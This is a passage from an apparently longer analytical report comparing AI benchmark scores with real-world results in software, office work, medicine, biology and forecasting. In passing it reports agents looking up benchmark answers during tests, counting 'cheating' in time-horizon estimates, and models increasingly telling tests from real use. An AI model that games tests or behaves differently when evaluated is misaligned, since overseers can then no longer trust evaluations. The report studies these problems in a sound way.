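It is harder to settle what a better set-up would achieve, because nobody can try every scaffold. People who agree on every definition can still disagree about this. Those who think testers usually miss a lot will expect another month of the expert's work to raise the 2% considerably, while those who think testers already find most of what a system can do will expect little change.

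## Whether test scores carry over to real work

Several groups have compared test scores with what happens when AI output reaches a project's maintainers, a client or a patient. The results in real use have mostly been worse than the scores suggested.

When a model does worse at real work than on a test, that doesn't always mean the test overestimated it. The model may lack an ability that the job requires and the test left out. But the people judging the work may also apply a stricter standard than the grader did, the user may not get the best work the model can do, or the study may deny the model the feedback that a human worker would get.

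### Patches that pass the tests

A fix passes SWE-bench Verified if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code also want a fix to be readable and follow the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

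Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The differences METR reports imply averages of just under 58% for the automated grader and just over 33% for the maintainers. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

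Some of this gap comes from the stricter standard. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, for example because they were verbose. Other rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else. In those cases, the test scores overestimate even the model's ability to fix the bug.

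The lack of feedback probably matters too. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR says it is not claiming that agents have a capability limitation, and thinks better prompting and elicitation could resolve many of the remaining problems. So the study is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how much of an agent's first draft a project can use, but weak evidence about the best those models could do.

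METR's set-up favoured the models in one respect, because it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automated grader. To check this, METR had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the grader had rejected valid work. That is a much lower rate than OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's hardest tasks would suggest. The fixes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions.

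Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, which would mean the gap is widening. METR calls this only suggestive. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. It shrinks to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counts only models that were the best of their time. It reverses for scikit-learn. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced.

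### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time, which merge rates don't measure. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%.

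The slowdown surprised METR because the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. But a model that can fix a bug alone may not help someone who already knows the code well. The developer has to explain the task, wait, and check the answer. Checking takes a while when the code would be rejected about half the time. The trial measured the developer and the tool together, and much of the gap between the benchmark scores and the trial result probably came from how the two worked together.

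In August 2025 METR started a follow-up in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

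A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine five-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten tasks, AI saves about 30% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 4%.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily report how long each task took. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is changing the study's design, but it still believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that developers have since abandoned, so I would not base any claim about current tools on it alone.

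### Research and office work

In October 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

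Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer relying on benchmark scores alone would have had no reason to prefer either. With so few tasks, though, another employer might find a smaller gap or find GPT-6.2 Astra ahead.

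A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still be far from completing the task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model can improve steadily while remaining unusable for a task, and then become usable quite suddenly.

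Most of the failures Epoch describes seem to come from the models themselves. They did well at coding and data analysis and worse at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Human testers have made much the same mistake. In the November test, models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that can't tell its work is worse will gain little from revising it alone.

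The lack of feedback may also explain part of the gap, since a new employee could have shown a draft to a colleague. The choice of tasks also makes the models look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, we can't infer how much of its work AI could take over from the finding that no model meets its standard.

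The Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers a broader sample of work by using freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. Epoch AI considers the index more realistic than two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents, because its tasks come from real projects, while experts devised the tasks in the other two.

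The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). Better elicitation may account for some of the rise. The Decoder describes a generous set-up for the July runs, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Even so, Claude Fable 5 fell short on about five out of six projects.

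Original research has been difficult for models too. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that they had never seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain. The study tested only one technique, so the percentage could be very different for another.

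### Patients and chatbots

The clearest example of a gap that arises between the model and its user comes from medicine. In a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. They asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

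| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question, even though the models had the medical knowledge. The conversations help explain why. Some people left out important symptoms, and many overlooked a correct suggestion because the chatbot had listed it among several others.

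The users don't deserve all the blame for this, since a good doctor asks about symptoms a patient forgot to mention and makes clear which possibility is urgent. The 94.9% is a reasonable measurement of medical knowledge, but it is about 60 points too high as an estimate of how well the public would do with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the simulations did not predict how real people would fare.

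The participants were imagining a situation rather than feeling ill, and all three models are now old. Newer chatbots may be better at asking questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they are.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, testers worry that a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by a team led by a different Hong, describes a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

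Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI was no help, and the result is compatible with a modest benefit.

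Models of that period already scored well on written biology tests. But a beginner with correct instructions still lacks manual skill and the experience to notice that a culture looks wrong.

A study from later that month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so these novices, like the patients, did not get everything the models could offer. The contrast between the two studies suggests that the tests overstated AI's help to novices far more for laboratory work than for computer work. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

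### Where real use runs ahead of the tests

There is less evidence that tests underestimate what AI systems can do in real work, and most of it concerns software. In early 2026 METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It found that they could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, as when rewriting an existing program or searching for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent. METR's own task suite had too few long tasks to measure the agents' best work. However, METR's evidence came from several benchmarks as well as from the workplace. In one of the benchmarks, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

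Epoch AI looked for signs of faster work in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would take an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates per day for each of 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
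| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of skilled work in a day unaided, so at face value the last column suggests that AI multiplied some engineers' output. The 2.0% at the start is only two days out of 101, and the share stayed near 1% for the rest of 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

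The estimates are rough, though. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the figures Epoch used are twice the true values, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do alone. Epoch also had to infer from timestamps which days people worked on each change.

Epoch points out that even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved. With AI, an engineer might add a feature in an afternoon that nobody would have spent three days writing by hand. The feature may be worth having, but the engineer hasn't saved three days. The contributors also work on the tool itself, so they are probably unusually good at using it. A 24-hour day can consist of a dozen small changes, so the data don't show that any agent completed a long task by itself.

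Attacks on real software offer more direct evidence. In a controlled test that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security patches that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because a patch reveals which code was faulty. The model did not clearly exceed its test results, since Epoch AI had already placed it just below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on its cybersecurity index.

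Finding a flaw that nobody knew about, as Google's system did in SQLite, is better evidence of what models can do in practice. But without a record of the unsuccessful searches, we can't tell how much the earlier tests underestimated the models.

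## Which error has been larger so far

To say which error has been larger, we need cases where someone measured an ability and someone later measured it again in the same model by a better method. The gap between the two results is an estimate of how wrong the first one was. We can't make this comparison for the flaw that Google's system found in SQLite, because there was no earlier score.

This standard rules out some striking evidence on both sides. Claude Mythos Preview's success at Cooling Tower doesn't count, because AISI had switched to a newer checkpoint. The attack on HAWK doesn't count either, because no earlier test had measured the model's ability at cryptanalysis. An agent that does nothing can earn 38 points on τ-bench, but that is the most this fault could add to a score, and nobody has shown how many of those points a real agent gained from it. GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons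 come from applying three counting rules to the same set of runs, so none of them is a correction of the others.

Nobody designed SWE-bench Verified to predict what maintainers would merge, so a low merge rate doesn't mean the benchmark failed to measure what it was designed to measure. But people read its scores as a measure of useful work, and the table below uses that interpretation.

### Sixteen scores measured twice

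| Target | Test and model | First result | Later result | First result was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test's own conditions | School mathematics, worst-affected models of early 2024 | Score on public problems | Up to 8% lower on new problems | Up to 8% too high |
| Test's own conditions | SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% with lookups blocked | 14 points too high |
| Test's own conditions | FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% with a corrected answer key | 37 points too low |
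| Test's own conditions | METR time horizon, GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes on an improved suite | Too high by a factor of 2.4 |
| Test's own conditions | METR time horizon, GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes on an improved suite | Too low by a factor of 1.6 |
| Test's own conditions | METR time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 12 hours after a fix to the curve fitting | Too high by a factor of 1.2 |
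| Rank among human candidates | Bar exam, GPT-4 | About the 90th percentile | 62nd among first-time candidates | 28 percentiles too high |
| Best performance | School mathematics, text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% with step-by-step answers | 30 points too low |
| Best performance | Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 out of 1 | 0.71 with tools and reasoning | 0.66 too low |
| Best performance | METR's 2024 agent tasks, GPT-4 | 30% | 38% with better scaffolds | 8 points too low, perhaps by chance |
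| Best performance | AISI hacking tasks, best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours with 20 times the tokens | Too low by a factor of 7 |
| Best performance | FrontierMath, six models | Score at 1 million tokens | 11.7 points higher at 10 million | 12 points too low |
| Best performance | SWE-Bench Pro, six models | Score at 16 million tokens | 0.3 points higher at 30 million | About right |
| Best performance | METR time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | Horizon with METR's scaffold | No clear change with Claude Code | About right |
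| Usefulness | SWE-bench Verified, five models | About 58% | About 33% that maintainers would merge | 24 points too high |
| Usefulness | Naming a relevant medical condition, three chatbots | 94.9% alone | Under 34.5% for people using them | At least 60 points too high |

Seven of the first results were too high, seven were too low and two were about right. The tie depends on which cases are in the table. For instance, METR's January 2026 update of its task suite lists old and new time horizons for seven models, and the new horizon is longer for five of the seven. Adding the five models that aren't already in the table would put underestimates ahead.

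### Why the sizes have no useful average

The rows use points, percentiles and factors, which don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. Suppose a model's success rate follows METR's curve, with a slope $\beta$ of 0.6. Doubling the model's time horizon then raises its success rate from 50% to 65% on one task, but only from 2% to 3.6% on a much harder one. A twofold error in the time horizon can therefore be an error of 15 points or of less than two, depending on the task.

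People also choose what to re-measure. Project Zero re-ran tests on which GPT-4 Turbo had done badly for reasons that a security researcher could guess, and Jain checked whether models were looking up a coding benchmark's answers because those answers were online. A re-measurement that confirms the first score is less interesting to publish, so such cases are probably under-represented. METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code is an exception.

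An average of errors measured against different targets would have no clear meaning, even with common units and a random sample. The same score can be 12 points too low for someone who wants to know the model's best performance and 24 points too high for someone who wants usable code, and the average of those errors would be wrong for both of them.

### Direction by target and by type of task

In the table, no first result overstated a model's best performance or understated its usefulness. Much of this pattern comes from how people make the comparisons. A researcher looking for a model's best performance keeps the old score if the new set-up does worse, so the correction can only go up. Maintainers apply all of the automated grader's requirements plus several more, so their verdicts can hardly raise the score. The medical study is better evidence because people using the chatbot could have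 caught its mistakes and beaten it, but they did far worse than it did.

The error could have gone in either direction only in the rows about a test's own conditions, and its direction varied among those rows. Of the errors measured in points, the largest was an underestimate caused by FrontierMath's answer key.

The sizes of the errors are more informative than their directions. Extra help raised scores a lot in hacking and advanced mathematics but hardly at all in ordinary coding. Usefulness fell furthest short of test scores where a person had to describe a problem and interpret the answer. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an algorithm grades it.

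### How wide the error bars are

Some of these errors may be noise. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time horizon paper, warned in a January 2026 METR note that many people overstate how precise the horizons are. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at the time, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For earlier models, the interval extended about a factor of two in each direction, and it widened once models could do most of the tasks in the suite.

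That interval reflects chance in which tasks were picked and how the runs turned out. Choices about whom to time and how to average their times add more uncertainty. According to Kwa, using ordinary averages instead of geometric ones would raise the average human times by about 25%. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the people METR timed were unrepresentative by as much as they typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

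Six of METR's seven re-measured horizons stayed inside their original intervals. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its original interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR also thinks the new suite has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new horizons don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-5's apparent gain of 55% could easily come from the change of tasks. AISI's sevenfold increase is harder to dismiss, because AISI kept the tasks and models the same and changed only the budget.

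Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. This difference is much larger than most of the errors in the table. Using a software horizon to measure office work in general could therefore cause a far larger error than any faulty grader would.

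Kwa still defends the long-run trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them barely changes the slope.

### Forecasts that were too low

A forecast can be wrong even when the scores behind it were accurate, because the forecaster also has to guess how fast scores will rise. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would find by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

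Five weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 12. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. In six runs, the model solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

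Cotra's starting horizon of about five hours was good enough, since METR's improved suite changed the figure only from 4 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The problem was the assumed growth rate. Cotra used roughly two doublings a year, close to the average since 2019, and then added a few hours. The faster rate since 2024 would have produced a forecast of 43 hours, and the rate during 2025 alone would have produced 54.

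METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether 24 hours or 100 hours was the better guess, because they range from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treats cheating. Cotra's March estimate also relied on a wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In August Cotra scored ten other predictions for Planned Obsolescence (2026) and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Mathematics was well ahead. Organising events was roughly on track, with no agent known to have planned a child's birthday party or a wedding by itself. Cotra notes that milestones tend to be easy to specify and therefore easier for AI.

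AISI also had to revise its estimate of how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling, from every 8 months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February. Over a year, the first rate gives 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, within a budget that AISI deliberately keeps low. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, but anyone who had used it as one would have underestimated both models.

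In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts on many subjects, and it has since compared their answers with what happened. Some were experts in the relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given an average probability of 25% to the results that AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 10%. For a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

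People in such surveys forecast scores, so inflated scores can make them look too pessimistic. Some of the rise on MMLU, one of the three benchmarks, came from practice at multiple-choice questions. That kind of inflation can't explain the Olympiad results, because the Olympiad sets new problems every year.

The institute's newer panel has been too cautious as well. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. The jump is less dramatic in problems solved than in percentages.

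In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize, around 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

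The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Errors affected about 19 of the 48 scored problems in the original, so a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 60%. But the errors can't have lowered the 2025 score much, because 5% on the whole test corresponds to about 8% on the sound problems. So nearly all of the rise came from better models or from testers getting more out of them.

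### Forecasts that were too high

At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, answered a survey about the year ahead. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
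| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected too much on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. But if every task that OpenAI's audit found seriously flawed had been impossible, no model could have reached the forecast of 88%. Some of those tasks were possible, since different models had together solved 87% of the benchmark.

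*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years, also overestimated progress on this benchmark. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) had raised this estimate to 70–90%. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, since the survey the project tracks shows no increase. AI had also sped up research and development much less than the scenario predicted, partly because it overestimated the initial speed-up.

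The actual speed-up may since have caught up with the scenario, in which AI speeds up software research and development 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In November, Newsroom America reported on a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This finding is hard to weigh because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

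Predictions about jobs and everyday work have the worst record. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as a miss, along with predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Only one of the site's five settled predictions came true, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its results don't fairly estimate how often forecasters are right.

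Developers have overestimated how much AI speeds up even their own work. In METR's first trial, they expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

Many companies also report little benefit so far. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that over 90% of executives saw no effect on employment and almost as many saw none on productivity. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo sees no financial payoff outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). One explanation, from Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026), is that most companies have bought AI tools for their staff without working out what to do next. These reports are mostly impressions, and executives may miss a gain just as the developers in METR's trial missed their slowdown,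 even afterwards.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, but revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which can be much more than the value they get from it. The record of predictions about jobs fits Nardo's (2026) argument in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records of predicting AI earned them on technical questions and have done worse on politics, the economy and culture.

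### Overstated usefulness and understated peak ability

A typical score may overstate how useful a model is while understating the best it can do, which would explain much of this. Both errors can occur at once because a model's best performance is almost always better than what an ordinary user gets from it, and a score can fall between the two.

In software, scores seem to fall between what AI systems can do on easily checked tasks and what they can do on typical work inside AI companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's suite. The writer had expected a factor of four. It also estimates that horizons are shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. These are one analyst's estimates, and they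 compare different kinds of task, so better elicitation would not lengthen horizons on METR's own tasks by the full factor of 20.

METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The update also found that some other abilities kept improving exponentially.

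Kwa's note suggests why this pattern might last. Developers can train models on any task a program can grade, so models become unusually good at the kind of task that is convenient for benchmarks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is hard.

The hypothesis fails in some other areas. Opus 4.8's 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro overstated even its ability to fix code without looking up the answer. In medicine, AISI found that a larger budget barely raised HealthBench scores, so there is little sign that those scores understated ability, though they did overstate usefulness. In hacking, a test with a small budget understates both what the model can do and how useful it is to an attacker who can pay for a long run.

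### Whether the balance has shifted

A second hypothesis is that tests mostly overestimated older models and now mostly underestimate agents. METR's re-measurements fit this hypothesis. With the improved suite, its estimates rose by 7% to 55% for all five models from 2025 and fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets on hacking tasks, and strict graders and wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's.

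Two of the largest underestimates in the table are early ones, from 2022 and 2024, when adding a short phrase to the prompt or giving the model a debugger could greatly raise a score. Those easy gains have mostly gone, because developers now train models to reason and use tools without prompting. Gains now come mainly from a larger token budget, which matters most on long tasks.

Overestimates have changed in a similar way. Leaked questions, the oldest cause of inflated scores, now inflate them less on easy tests because models could have answered those questions anyway. But newer agents are better at finding answers during a test. Blocking lookups on SWE-Bench Pro lowered Opus 4.8's score far more than that of the older Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly perfectly on the repaired version of that benchmark, which leaves no room for a large underestimate.

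There is therefore good evidence of a shift for hacking with a fixed budget, but little evidence elsewhere. The causes of error have clearly changed, but it is much less certain that the overall balance between overestimates and underestimates has. To find out, someone would have to use the same improved method to re-measure both the best performance and the usefulness of old and new models. METR's update comes closest, but it covers only performance under its own test conditions, and it lists old and new figures side by side for only seven models.

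## What each side concludes from weak evaluations

Companies and governments have to decide which models to buy, restrict or release long before anyone measures the scores again. People who agree that the tests are poor still recommend very different decisions. Writing out their arguments as premises and conclusions makes it easier to see where they disagree.

### Discounting the scores

People who think scores are too high usually argue like this:

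1. Leaked answers, shortcuts and narrow questions raise scores without raising the ability that the test names.
2. Most of the evidence for rapid progress consists of rising scores.
3. So we have little reason to believe in rapid progress, and anyone who relies on an AI system should ask how it performs in real use.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warns policymakers that high scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems don't establish "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning". It advises them to ask what exactly someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) write that static benchmarks, internal demos and short-term tests "reveal little about real-world performance". They want regular evaluation throughout a system's use, and argue that procurement and performance-measurement law already gives public bodies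 the authority to do this.

Medicine offers an example of what they fear. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

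The second premise is weaker than it was, because AI has proved open conjectures, which is evidence of progress that doesn't come from benchmarks. The advice to ask for evidence from real use doesn't depend on that premise, and the example of the sepsis tool supports the advice. But the advice works better for useful abilities than for dangerous ones. A hospital can pilot a tool before relying on it, but real use may not show that a model can attack a power company until such an attack happens.

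### Adding a safety margin

People who think scores are too low start from what a failure proves:

1. A failed test shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and budget that the testers tried.
2. After release, many more people will try, some of them with better tools and more money.
3. So a failed test doesn't show that a model is safe, and developers should act as if it can do more than its scores suggest.

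Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that models now more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

The first half of the conclusion follows from the premises, but the second half is incomplete because the premises don't establish how much more the model can do. They are consistent with a margin of 10% or a hundredfold.

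### Fast capabilities and slow effects

People can doubt that AI will change society quickly without doubting the scores. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of social change will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change".

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of only 30%. They treat this as the start of the analysis and then ask whether trials could be faster too, for example by testing drugs in simulation.

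This forecast depends on evidence about organisations, so accurate scores of 100% on every benchmark wouldn't refute it, and proof that all the scores were inflated would hardly support it. Its opponents reply that sufficiently capable AI will remove the bottlenecks itself. Kapoor and colleagues call that view technological determinism and say its proponents often ignore the obstacles instead of explaining how AI would overcome them.

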